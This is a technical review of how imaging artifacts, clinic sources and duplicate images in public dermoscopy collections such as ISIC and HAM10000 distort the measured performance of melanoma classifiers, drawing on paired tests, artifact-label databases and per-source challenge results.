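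For comparison, F1 calculated from the counts in the Heidelberg studies fell by about 27 points with ink, 7 with large dark corners and at least 42 with the worst scale bar. These falls depend on how many lesions in each test set were malignant, so they only show that the research networks and the product are in the same broad range. F1 also can't distinguish a shift in scores from worse ranking of lesions, because both add false alarms.

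### Hair and gel bubbles

Hair is harder to test than a scale bar because it is harder to add realistically to an image. The GAN study used extra measures to make inserted hair look realistic. Bansal and Sundaramurthy (2023), in *Integrated convolutional neural network for skin cancer classification*, also simulated hair on dermoscopic images. They used these images alongside the public HAM10000 collection to study how hair affects a classifier and whether painting it out helps. The paired evidence on hair is weaker than the evidence on ink, scale bars or dark corners because both hair papers used research networks, while the other evidence covers a product that clinics could buy.

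Even a realistic test would leave the cause of a score change unclear if the added hair crossed the lesion. The hair could hide part of the lesion, the classifier could have learned to link hair with a diagnosis, or it could mistake hairs for pigment lines. Comparing hairs placed only on the surrounding skin with hairs placed only on the lesion would help separate these causes.

No one seems to have published a test that compares the same lesions with and without gel bubbles. *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device* reports that bubbles and poor focus made lesions from one clinic's contact dermoscope harder for several CNNs to classify. But the researchers did not compare lesions this way, and the pictures also had fewer pixels per millimetre than the training images, so the bubbles could have done a lot of harm or almost none.

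The effect of bubbles would be easy to test directly in a clinic. An operator could photograph a lesion with bubbles in the fluid, press them out and photograph it again. The operator would also need two bubble-free photographs of each lesion, because a network's score can change between any two photographs, and any effect of bubbles would have to exceed that variation. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues studied this variation in a commercial CNN, using sequential pictures of the same lesions, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*.

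### Blur, colour and lighting

Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, tested distortions that affect the whole image. They trained two CNNs, Inception-v3 and Wide ResNet, to separate melanoma from other lesions, then distorted the test images by set amounts. They had first cropped the ISIC images by hand, partly because their early networks had used the large coloured discs beside some nevi as cues. They averaged the results over nine random splits of the data.

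| Change to the test images | AUC, Wide ResNet | AUC, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Slight blur (1 pixel) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Moderate blur (2.17 pixels) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Strong blur (4.5 pixels) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Strong shift towards blue | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Strong shift towards red | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 40% darker | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 40% brighter | 0.86 | 0.87 |
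| Strong increase in saturation | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Slight blur barely lowered performance, but moderate blur lowered it by more than the gap between an expert and an average dermatologist. Petrie and colleagues took the size of that gap from earlier studies. Motion blur did less harm, perhaps because it smears detail in only one direction. Changes in colour saturation had little effect.

The same networks also learned to choose between biopsy and follow-up. Petrie and colleagues concluded that a blue shift hurt this task more than blur did. At the strongest settings, this was true for Wide ResNet, whose AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.84 with the blue shift and to 0.87 with blur. But blur did more harm to Inception-v3, whose AUC fell to 0.78 with blur and 0.84 with the blue shift. The strengths of different types of change are not comparable in any case, because no natural scale equates a few pixels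 of blur with a colour shift.

Petrie and colleagues reported specificity at a fixed sensitivity, 84% for the melanoma task, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for every distortion. Their results therefore reflect only changes in how well a model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. With the strongest blur, Wide ResNet's specificity at that sensitivity fell from 85% to 35%. A distortion that raised every score equally would not change this measure. Large dark corners would have passed the test, even though they more than tripled the product's false alarms at its fixed threshold. Clinics use a fixed threshold, so a test for clinical use also needs to measure performance at that threshold.

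Blur also differs from scale bars because it destroys fine detail in the lesion that a dermatologist would want too, so a classifier can do worse on blurred pictures without relying on any shortcut. A retrained network might cope better with blur, but it could not recover detail that the blur had removed completely.

Other Heidelberg researchers, including some at the German Cancer Research Center, similarly found that even small deviations in how someone takes a picture can lead to a wrong diagnosis, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Diagnose von Hautkrebs*. They argued that physicians should keep supervising automated diagnosis.

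### What a paired test establishes

A paired test can show that an artifact caused a change in the score, because only the artifact differs between the two pictures. A comparison between different patients can't show this. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, reports that the effect of artifacts on performance in the 2019 ISIC challenge varied by diagnosis. That result came from different lesions, though, and the pictures with hair or ink may also have come from other clinics, body sites or age groups.

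Comparing pictures of the same lesion also shows changes that cancel out in the totals. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* compared dermoscopic and ordinary close-up pictures of the same 350 lesions. The network was correct on 279 dermoscopic pictures and 241 close-ups, a difference of 38. But it was correct only on the dermoscopic picture for 76 lesions and only on the close-up for 38, so changing the type of picture changed whether it was right for 114 lesions. The 15 extra false alarms from large dark corners are also a net figure, so more than 15 benign lesions may have become false alarms while others stopped being false alarms.

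The two pictures in the close-up comparison differ in magnification, glare, framing and visible depth, so researchers can't tell from the result which difference mattered. When they insert an artifact digitally, they know exactly what changed, but the artifact has to resemble a real one. Realism is a minor concern for scale bars, which software draws in ordinary use. It matters more for dark corners, because a painted edge may lack the gradual shading that a real lens produces.

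Image generators can make more natural-looking changes, but with less control over what changes. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) alters features of a lesion with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The paper warns that one adjustment can change several features at once, that the images can look unrealistic and that the colours can drift. A pasted ruler looks cruder but adds only the ruler. The paper also proposes testing the audit on control classifiers trained to use a known feature, since an audit that misses a deliberate dependence can't be trusted to find an accidental one.

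### What it leaves open

None of the tests of Moleanalyzer-Pro established why the scores changed. The scale bars may have affected scores because they were linked to a diagnosis in the private training set, because they were rare or absent in that set, or because the classifier confused them with a sign of disease.

Paired tests also add the artifact to every lesion, whereas in a clinic only some pictures have it. Petrie and colleagues compare the problem to calculating risk, which multiplies the harm of an event by its probability. They point out that a researcher must know how often blur occurs and how strong it usually is.

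In the Heidelberg figures, the worst scale bar lowers specificity by 87.9 points where it appears. If it appeared in 5% of a clinic's pictures of benign lesions, it would lower the clinic's overall specificity by about 4.4 points. Large dark corners lower specificity by about 8.7 points, so they would have the same effect if they appeared in about half of the benign pictures. The worst scale bar is about ten times as harmful per picture, but a clinic that rarely prints scale bars and owns an old dermoscope has more reason to worry about dark corners.

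## How often artifacts occur in public collections, and with which diagnoses

The public collections list a diagnosis for each lesion but not whether the picture contains a ruler or a hair, so researchers have had to add those labels themselves. Their ruler counts for one archive differ by more than a factor of ten.

### How researchers find the artifacts

Bissoto and colleagues looked at 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for dermatologists, and recorded by hand which of seven artifacts each image contained. This is the most direct method, but it is slow, and Gómez-Martínez and colleagues point out that more than 12,000 images were available in the 2018 set. They also object that the annotation had no defined procedure that someone else could repeat. Without one, two careful people can disagree about whether to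 count a single faint hair at the edge of a picture.

A program can apply fixed rules instead. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues built detectors for straight line segments running in nearly the same direction (rulers), dark pixels along the edge of the frame (dark corners) and more than 300 strongly blue pixels (ink). Such rules take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they miss artifacts that don't fit their criteria. The ink rule covers blue and blue-black tones, so it probably misses the red and green ink that Wegley and colleagues list among the colours in the archive. It can also flag things that aren't ink, and a few parallel hairs can trigger the ruler rule.

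Bissoto and colleagues also trained one network per artifact on their hand labels. On ISIC images, the AUC for detecting an artifact ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches, so they ran the networks on all 25,331 images of the 2019 challenge. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) also relies on labels inferred this way. However, a detector may work badly on images unlike its training set. On the Atlas, AUC fell to 0.703 for rulers and 0.757 for ink. The 2019 challenge pooled images from several centres, so the inferred labels are less trustworthy for clinics whose images look different from the hand-labelled ones.

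A trained detector may not rely on the artifact itself. When Bissoto and colleagues covered 90% of each picture with a black box, the patch detector's AUC fell only from 0.982 to 0.979. Patches are large, and some may have extended past the box. But the detector could also have learned to recognize pictures from the study that used patches, in which case it would label them all as having a patch, even those without one.

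In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use a skin lesion classifier to find artifacts. They take a few pictures known to contain a ruler, for example, and find the direction in the network's internal activations that best separates them from other pictures. They then rank the rest of the collection along that direction, check only the top of the ranking by eye, correct the labels and repeat. The method can also find artifacts nobody thought to list, such as a bluish tint. However, it mainly finds pictures that resemble the starting examples in the network's representation, and a ruler that barely affects the activations will rank too low to be checked. Pahde and colleagues found that their own labels had missed rulers in some of the highest-ranked pictures.

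### DermArtifactDB and its errors

DermArtifactDB is the largest set of artifact labels with expert review. It covers 20,211 images: 19,000 from ISIC 2019, 1,011 from Derm7pt (taken from the Interactive Atlas) and 200 from PH2, a Portuguese hospital collection. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labeled each image for the presence or absence of seven artifacts, 141,477 labels in all. They ran the detectors described above, three per artifact with a majority vote, and then a transformer network that predicts all seven artifacts together. They kept the labels on which the two systems agreed. A computer vision researcher and a dermatologist decided the rest independently, then discussed any differences.

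The two reviewers made 10,711 decisions, including every label in PH2, and agreed on 94.3% of them before discussion. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.88 overall. It was 1.00 for patches, 0.98 for rulers and 0.96 for dark corners, but only 0.76 for gel bubbles and 0.69 for gel borders. Most of these decisions were hard cases on which the two systems had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary pictures is probably higher. But the reviewers could see both systems' predictions and a map of the image areas the transformer had focused on, which may have pushed them towards the same answer.

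Review of disagreements can't catch an error that both systems make. To estimate how common such errors are, the reviewers inspected a random sample of 570 ISIC images on which the systems had agreed, and corrected 110 of 3,990 labels (2.76%). In 71 cases the systems had marked an artifact that was absent, and in 39 they had missed one that was present. The error rate was higher in PH2, which experts had labelled independently of the systems. There, 74 of the 1,343 labels on which the systems agreed (5.51%) contradicted the experts' labels. The rates may differ partly because the images differ, and partly because reviewers accept a machine's label more readily than they would choose it themselves. The two rates imply between 3,400 and 6,800 errors among the roughly 124,000 ISIC labels on which the systems agreed.

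Hair is an example of how such errors arise. Under the written criteria, one visible hair is enough for a positive label, but the hair detector requires hair to cover more than 3% of the picture. The detector works at 512 × 512 pixels, where a hair three pixels wide that crosses the whole picture covers about 0.6%, so it takes more than five such hairs to pass the threshold. A picture with one hair gets the right label only if the transformer detects it and a reviewer then agrees. The reported prevalence of hair is therefore likely to be too low by the database's own criteria, though the sample check found more false positives than misses across all seven artifacts.

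| Artifact | ISIC 2019 (19,000 images) | Derm7pt (1,011 images) | PH2 (200 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 56.8% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Gel bubbles | 37.2% | 76.2% | 34.0% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 1.7% | 92.0% |
| Ruler markings | 20.3% | infrequent | none |

Dark corners appear in nearly every PH2 picture and almost no Derm7pt picture. Equipment and cropping can explain a difference that large, but skin disease can't. A network trained on both collections could use dark corners to tell which one a picture came from, which would help it predict the diagnosis if one collection has a larger share of melanomas.

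The labels don't record size, so a ruler across half the picture and one tick mark at the edge both count as a ruler. Dark corners are also labeled without their size, although only the large ones did much harm to Moleanalyzer-Pro's performance. Wegley and colleagues' masks mark the affected pixels, so someone could use them to separate the large corners from the small ones without looking at all the pictures again.

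### One archive, 260 rulers or several thousand

| Labels | Images | With rulers | With dark corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Martínez and colleagues | 19,000 | about 3,860 (20.3%) | about 6,210 (32.7%) |
| Wegley and colleagues | 25,331 | 3,445 (13.6%) | 9,187 (36.3%) |
| Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition* | 25,331 | 260 (1.0%) | 795 (3.1%) |

All three rows describe images from the 2019 ISIC challenge. Rane and colleagues took their artifact labels, including the 260 rulers, from Pahde's annotations. Their 795 pictures with dark corners are those with a black circular frame from the lens, which they removed before training.

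The ruler counts differ mainly because the studies used different criteria. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues accept a single tick mark or part of an edge. Pahde and colleagues were looking for examples of an artifact that a network had learned to represent, and did not need to find every one. The dark corner counts seem to differ for the same reason. Wegley and colleagues count any shadowed corner, while the smaller figure covers only pictures with a distinct black circle. In both columns, the broad count is more than ten times the narrow one.

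Wegley and colleagues found fewer rulers than Gómez-Martínez and colleagues even though they covered 6,331 more images. They detected rulers with ChimeraNet, a network that outlines hair and rulers, and corrected its output by hand where they thought necessary. Three reviewers then checked all the ink masks and two checked all the dark corner masks, but there was no equivalent check for rulers. On an earlier test, ChimeraNet's outlines had a Jaccard index of 0.65, meaning the area shared with the correct outline was 65% of the area covered by either. Small rulers at the edge of the frame are the most likely to have been missed. False positives in DermArtifactDB could also explain part of the difference, but its reviewers agreed almost perfectly on rulers, and most of the corrections in their sample checks concerned bubbles, dark corners and hair.

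An artifact's position may matter as well. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a bright rectangular ruler recurs in the upper-right corner of pictures in HAM10000, one of the collections that make up ISIC 2019. The fixed position suggests one device or one clinic's routine. Someone labelling obvious rulers beside the lesion could easily overlook a ruler in the corner.

### Why a correlation of 0.18 can be enormous

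These prevalences don't show how often each artifact occurs with each diagnosis. Hair appears in more than half of the ISIC pictures, but if it is equally common on melanomas and nevi, the factor in the odds rule is 1 and hair doesn't help a network tell them apart. A rare artifact can be a far better predictor.

Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between their seven artifacts and malignancy. The largest correlations that Rane and colleagues highlight in the Pahde labels are also fairly small: 0.22 between a red colour cast and nevi, 0.18 between rulers and melanoma, and 0.16 between reflections and benign keratosis, a common harmless growth.

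These numbers are easy to misread because the maximum correlation between two yes-or-no variables depends on how common each one is. Melanomas make up 4,522 of the 25,331 ISIC images, or 18%. If only 260 images have rulers, the correlation between ruler and melanoma can't exceed about 0.22, even if all 260 show melanomas. A correlation of 0.18 means that roughly 220 of them do. In that case, rulers appear on about 4.9% of melanomas and 0.2% of other lesions, a ratio of about 27. Under the odds rule, that ratio would raise a lesion's score from 0.20 to 0.87.

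That estimate depends on the accuracy of the labels. Pahde and colleagues concentrated their main search for artifacts on melanoma pictures. If the starting examples of rulers also came mostly from melanomas, the search would have found more pictures like them, and the labels would exaggerate the link. If the 3,445 ruler pictures counted by Wegley and colleagues include the 260, and the other 3,185 are spread evenly over the remaining melanomas and other lesions, rulers would appear on about 17% of melanomas and 13% of everything else. The factor would then drop from 27 to about 1.3 and the correlation to about 0.05, and the lesion at 0.20 would move only to 0.25.

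Gómez-Martínez and colleagues report how often artifacts occur and how often they occur together, but not how often they occur with each diagnosis. Nobody seems to have published the frequency of rulers by diagnosis, although calculating it needs no new annotation. DermArtifactDB identifies each image by its original file name, so anyone can match its ruler labels to the ISIC diagnoses.

Papers also disagree on whether rulers are linked with benign or malignant lesions. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* cites earlier work linking them with benign lesions, whereas Pahde and colleagues describe rulers and skin markers beside malignant ones. Both could be right about different rulers. A tick scale that one clinic's camera adds during routine mole checks would appear with benign lesions, while a ruler that a surgeon lays beside a tumour would appear with malignant ones. A single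 yes-or-no label combines the two kinds, so the opposite links partly cancel. This may be one reason Bissoto and colleagues found so little.

Later papers often trace the concern about rulers to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), citing its remark that a classifier was more likely to call a picture malignant if it contained a ruler. The three-page article is best read as an early warning, since it doesn't establish how large the effect was or whether it would hold for other rulers. In later tests on paired images, scale bars also shifted Moleanalyzer-Pro toward malignant, while inserted rulers mostly shifted research networks the other way.

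The red colour cast must be much more common than the 260 rulers, because a correlation of 0.22 would require more than 1,000 pictures with the cast even if all of them showed nevi. A colour cast can come from the camera or the light source, and if it does, it fits Bissoto and colleagues' suspicion that differences in equipment matter more than rulers or ink. Reflections are harder to judge, because keratoses often have a rough, scaly surface that may reflect more light. If so, a reflection is partly a sign of the growth and doesn't meet the definition of a shortcut.

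### Coloured patches

The clearest link in the ISIC archive is between coloured patches and benign moles. Researchers variously call the same objects coloured patches, discs, circle markers or band-aids. *Multi-Class CNN for Classification of Multispectral and Autofluorescence Skin Lesion Clinical Images* (Lihacova, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2022) reports coloured circle markers in about 200 archive images, all of them showing nevi (moles). The Pahde labels include 184 band-aids in the 2019 challenge set.

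The patches come from the study of nevi in children described earlier. Melanoma is very rare in children, so almost all the lesions in that study are benign, and a patch predicts a benign diagnosis only because it identifies the study. A network could also recognize the study from other traces, such as its cameras or the look of young skin, so painting out the patches would not necessarily remove the shortcut. The number of patches in a training set depends on how much of that study its compilers included.

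If all 184 patches are on nevi, the correlation between patch and nevus is still only about 0.08, because patches are rare and about half the collection consists of nevi without one. The factor in the odds rule is nevertheless extreme. None of the 4,522 melanomas has a patch, so the true rate among melanomas is unlikely to be above 3 in 4,522, or 0.07%, compared with about 0.9% among the other lesions. The factor is therefore probably below 0.075. A network that had learned it fully would cut the score of a melanoma with a patch from 0.90 to 0.40 or lower, and would miss the cancer at a threshold of 0.5.

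Ink probably has the opposite effect to patches, if it has any. It raised scores in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, and Pahde and colleagues associate skin markers with malignant lesions, although ISIC overall has almost equal counts of ink on melanomas and nevi. A classifier trained on the archive could therefore make false alarms because of ink and miss cancers because of patches. In a test on images with a mixture of artifacts, these errors might leave the average score almost unchanged, wrongly suggesting that the classifier ignores artifacts. Each artifact needs its own test, with results reported separately by diagnosis.

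Testing on PH2 or the Atlas would not reveal the patch problem either. PH2 contains no patches, and Bissoto and colleagues found none in the Atlas, so a network that lowers its melanoma score when a patch is present would not make that error on these pictures. The error could go unnoticed until the network was given a picture of a melanoma next to a patch.

Lihacova and colleagues worried about rulers and markers but accepted hair, shadows, poor focus, jewellery and tattoos because they thought these occur at random. The DermArtifactDB figures are a reason to doubt this for hair, which appears in 37.5% of PH2 pictures and 64.8% of Derm7pt pictures. The frequency of hair depends on where the pictures came from, so it can differ between two diagnoses if different clinics supplied the pictures for each. These figures aren't evidence that hair is linked to melanoma.

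### An opportunity is not a use

Counts by diagnosis can show a link between an artifact and a diagnosis that a network could have learned, and Bissoto and colleagues' detectors show that ordinary networks can be trained to recognise all seven artifacts. Neither result establishes that a diagnostic network's score depends on the artifact. The lesion may be easier to learn from than the ruler, or the ruler may be so rare that using it hardly reduces the training error.

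Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on ISIC images without black circular frames, so it could not have learned to associate frames with melanoma. They then pasted frames onto melanoma images in the test set, raising the correlation between frame and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. They audited the classifier with a linear probe, a common method that checks whether the frame's presence can be read from the network's internal activations. The probe's estimate of the frame's importance rose with the correlation, reaching 12%, because it reflected the pattern in the test images. Their own method, which accounts for the other artifacts and the diagnosis, kept the estimate below 1%. An auditor who found a strong correlation in a collection and a positive probe result could therefore wrongly conclude that a network uses an artifact it never learned to use.

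The correlation must also be present in the network's own training images, so the ISIC labels are not evidence for or against a shortcut in a product with a private training set, such as Moleanalyzer-Pro.

There is some evidence that networks use these shortcuts when they are available. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) found that classifiers trained on ISIC images used band-aids, rulers and skin markers. This finding rests on visualisations of what the networks had learned, which are easier to misinterpret than a change in score on paired pictures. Lihacova and colleagues put black markers on patients' skin to help align several pictures of each lesion, and found that one of the larger networks they tried often focused on the markers. They took this as a sign that the network had overfitted to a small data set. If the markers were equally common for every diagnosis, the network focused on them even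 though their presence could not help it tell diagnoses apart.

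## Image sources and duplicates in public collections

Some of the links between artifacts and diagnoses probably arose when researchers pooled images from several clinics. Clinics differ in their cameras and in the proportion of their patients who have cancer, so a network that can recognise the clinic can use it to help predict the diagnosis. Pooling also created duplicates, and the same image can appear in several collections, sometimes under different names. If a network is tested on an image it was trained on, its score will overstate how well it classifies new images.

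### How the collections came together

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 pictures taken over 20 years at the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna and at Cliff Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The pictures form four series. The table leaves out diagnoses other than melanoma and nevus.

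| Series | Camera | Images | Melanomas | Nevi | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | DermLite Fluid or DL3 | 2,259 | 342 | 803 | 100% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | Heine Dermaphot, on film | 439 | 67 | 350 | 100% |
| Vienna, current database | mostly DermLite FOTO | 3,363 | 680 | 1,832 | 77.1% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | MoleMax HD | 3,954 | 24 | 3,720 | 1.2% |

Clinicians in Vienna use the MoleMax system to follow high-risk patients with many moles, usually every 6 to 12 months. Tschandl and colleagues accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed over three visits or 1.5 years. For other benign lesions without a tissue sample, they relied on confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly the level of single cells, or on two dermatologists independently giving the same benign diagnosis. They excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, so the collection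 lacks some of the hardest cases.

They also made the pictures look more alike by centring the lesions in the scanned slides and MoleMax pictures, trimming black borders from the slides, correcting dark or yellowish pictures and discarding those in which gel bubbles blocked the view. But they left the surrounding skin as it was, and it differs between the sites. The Queensland patients typically have severe sun damage, with brown spots and widened blood vessels around the lesion.

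BCN20000 comes from one hospital, the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, which receives difficult cases from other centres in the region. *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) describes 18,946 pictures of 5,583 lesions, which doctors took with three cameras between 2010 and 2016. The collection includes lesions that are on nails or mucosa, are too big for the dermoscope or have little pigment. Pathologists confirmed every cancer. Benign lesions were confirmed by pathology, confocal microscopy or a clinical diagnosis by two experienced dermatologists.

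The yearly ISIC challenges drew on these collections and on others:

| Year | Main sources | Training images | Melanomas in training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | early ISIC archive | 900 | 19% | 379 |
| 2017 | early ISIC archive | 2,000 | 19% | 600 |
| 2018 | HAM10000 | 10,015 | 11% | 1,512 |
| 2019 | HAM10000, BCN20000, New York | 25,331 | 18% | 8,238 |
| 2020 | Barcelona, Brisbane, New York, Sydney, Vienna | 33,126 | 2% | 10,982 |

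The early archive was even more lopsided. In February 2018, 9,251 of its 13,786 dermoscopic pictures, or two thirds, came from SONIC, the study of nevi in children that used the coloured patches. A classifier trained on the whole archive would have learned what benign moles look like mostly from pictures of children's skin.

### A model that reads only the clinic

Suppose clinic A, a cancer referral centre, supplies images of 80 melanomas and 20 nevi, and clinic B, which does routine mole checks, supplies images of 20 melanomas and 80 nevi. Clinic A's dermoscope leaves a black frame around its images and clinic B's doesn't. A model that uses only the frame gives every image from clinic A a melanoma score of 0.8 and every image from clinic B a score of 0.2.

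The 100 melanomas and 100 nevi form 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 pairs, the melanoma comes from clinic A and the nevus from clinic B, so the melanoma scores higher. In 400 pairs, the melanoma comes from B and the nevus from A, so the nevus scores higher. In the remaining 3,200, both lesions come from the same clinic, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80, even though the model uses no information about the lesion.

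The model gives every picture from the same clinic the same score, so its AUC within each clinic is 0.5. You could not detect this from its accuracy, because at a threshold of 0.5 it calls every picture from clinic A malignant and every picture from clinic B benign, which is right 80% of the time in each clinic.

A real network would combine the frame with the lesion's appearance. Under the odds rule, a frame multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4 and its absence divides them by 4. A melanoma at clinic B that would score 0.70 on appearance alone would score 0.37 without a frame, and the network would miss it.

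The public collections contain links of this kind. In HAM10000, 55% of the nevi but only 2% of the melanomas come from the MoleMax series. A model that could only tell MoleMax pictures from the rest would have an AUC of about 0.77 for melanoma against nevus, close to the invented example. In the 2019 challenge set, Barcelona supplied 63% of the melanomas and 33% of the nevi, so recognising Barcelona pictures alone would give an AUC of about 0.65.

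Image sources should not be hard to recognise. *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis for the Early Detection* gives the picture size as 600 × 450 pixels for HAM10000 and 1024 × 1024 for BCN20000. Software usually resizes pictures to a common square before the network processes them, which removes the difference in size but can leave traces of it. For example, if the software squeezes the wider HAM10000 pictures into the square, a round mole becomes narrow.

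Around 20% of the BCN20000 pictures also have a dark frame, whereas Tschandl and colleagues cropped the scanned slides and the MoleMax pictures from Vienna by hand. If this makes frames more common in the Barcelona pictures, they will appear more often with melanoma, even if dermatologists had no more reason to photograph cancers with a frame. This may partly explain why earlier studies linked black frames with malignant lesions.

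Using the clinic as a clue to the diagnosis is sometimes reasonable. A doctor at a referral centre is right to be more suspicious than one doing routine checks, because more of the patients have cancer. But the proportion of cancers in a public collection depends on which pictures its compilers selected. Tschandl and colleagues limited the MoleMax nevi to those with long follow-up or a pathology report, and took only the latest picture of each. The 24 melanomas among almost 4,000 pictures therefore don't measure how often that camera is used to photograph a cancer. A network that has learned to use the camera as a clue will also keep doing so when another hospital buys the same camera model for a different kind of patient.

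### Copies within and between the ISIC years

Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, searched the 2016 to 2020 challenge sets for duplicates and deleted 14,310 of the 71,372 training files (20%). Most of these were duplicated across years. They removed the entire 2018 training set, HAM10000 (10,015 files), because the 2019 set includes all of it. Someone who pools the years will encounter these copies, unlike someone who trains and tests within one year's official split.

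Cassidy and colleagues searched for duplicates by comparing files byte by byte, which can't match a picture with a smaller version of itself. They then compared the identification codes in the file names, because 2,074 files in the 2019 training set have "downsampled" in their names. They found matches for 594 of the 600 pictures in the 2017 test set, so a network trained on the full 2019 set would have been trained on versions of 99% of those test pictures. They also found matches for 95 of the 379 pictures (25%) in the 2016 test set.

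Other counts also show heavy overlap among the early sets. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) reports that 1,940 images appear in at least two of the 2016 to 2018 sets for outlining lesions. All three sets share 706 images, although the 2016 set has only 900 training images.

Few researchers seem to have accounted for duplicates. Cassidy and colleagues looked at 35 well-cited papers that used ISIC images. Of these, 22 combined more than one collection, and only 5 of the 35 mentioned removing duplicates. Some of the others may have removed them without reporting it.

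### Several pictures of one lesion

Removing identical files still leaves different pictures of the same lesion. Vienna's current database includes sets of three pictures of one lesion at different magnifications, and BCN20000 averages 3.4 pictures per lesion. In the 2019 training set, the 23,247 pictures with a lesion identifier show only 11,848 lesions. Cassidy and colleagues kept such pictures because a second magnification can add useful detail.

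Multiple pictures of the same lesion do no harm in training as long as they all stay on the same side of the split. Suppose a researcher assigns each picture at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. If a lesion has three pictures and one is in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The network can then get the diagnosis right by memorizing that lesion. Pictures of different lesions on one patient cause a weaker version of the problem. The 2020 training set has 33,126 pictures, and Cassidy and colleagues give two counts of the patients in it, about 2,000 and about 3,000.

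Researchers can avoid this only if the identifiers are kept, and derived collections often drop them. DermaMNIST is a benchmark made from HAM10000. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports duplicates, wrong labels and leakage between its training and evaluation sets, and corrects them where possible.

Public images also get duplicated when people re-upload data sets. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* uses a copy of the 2017 challenge data from the data-sharing site Kaggle. The copy has 2,750 labelled pictures, more than the 2,000 in the official training set, so it must combine the official parts. The researchers had no easy way to tell which pictures came from the same patient, so they split the data by picture and warned that their accuracy might be too high.

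### How much leakage inflates a score

Test pictures copied from the training set can inflate a network's measured accuracy. For example, a network that classifies 80% of new pictures and all copied pictures correctly will score 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85% if a quarter of the test set is copied, and 90% if half is copied.

Cassidy and colleagues did not measure how much the duplicates inflated results, because they never trained the same networks with the duplicates left in. *An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) makes that comparison on the 2018 to 2020 sets. After 11,542 training images and 78 test images were removed, the network's average accuracy fell from 97.90% to 94.07%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 2.1% to 5.9%.

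Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because removing so many images also changes which lesions are in the test set. The researchers describe a random split that preserves the proportions of the diagnoses but do not mention keeping pictures of the same lesion together, so the cleaned figure may still be too high.

Leakage can also hide shortcuts. A network that has memorised the test pictures can classify them correctly without a ruler or an ink mark, so removing the artifact might barely change its score. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network never relied on it.

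### The 2019 challenge by source

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed 129 sets of predictions that 64 teams submitted to the 2019 ISIC challenge. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the test pictures associated with HAM10000 and 58.8% on those from Barcelona. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged over the diagnoses. The average drop across all algorithms was 22.3 points.

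The algorithms scored lower on the Barcelona test images than on HAM10000, probably because the Barcelona lesions were harder to classify. Both Vienna and Barcelona supplied training images, so the gap does not show how a classifier performs at a new clinic. No lesion appeared in both the training and test sets, so leakage did not cause the gap. The Barcelona test set also included diagnoses absent from training, which the algorithms almost never recognised. With those diagnoses excluded, the median algorithm still scored 49% on Barcelona against 68% on HAM10000.

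Combalia and colleagues also broke down the average results of the 25 best algorithms by source.

| Source of test pictures | Melanomas correct | Nevi correct |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 70% | 74% |
| Queensland | 68% | 73% |
| Vienna, current database | 71% | 88% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 100% | 90% |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 0% | 99% |
| "External" | 75% | 92% |

The MoleMax row is what we would expect if the algorithms used image source as a shortcut. Almost every training picture with that camera's look was benign, and the algorithms classified every MoleMax melanoma as a nevus. With the HAM10000 counts, the odds rule multiplies the odds of melanoma for a MoleMax picture by about 0.04, which would lower a melanoma's score from 0.90 to 0.26. Combalia and colleagues also thought the different mixes of melanomas and nevi probably explained the result.

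There are two reasons for caution. If the test pictures had the same proportions as HAM10000, only three or four of them would be MoleMax melanomas. Melanomas found while monitoring moles may also be early and look much like moles, so algorithms could miss them without recognising the camera. Photographing the same early melanomas with both the MoleMax and a DermLite would separate the two explanations. Doctors in Vienna photographed some of the MoleMax melanomas with both.

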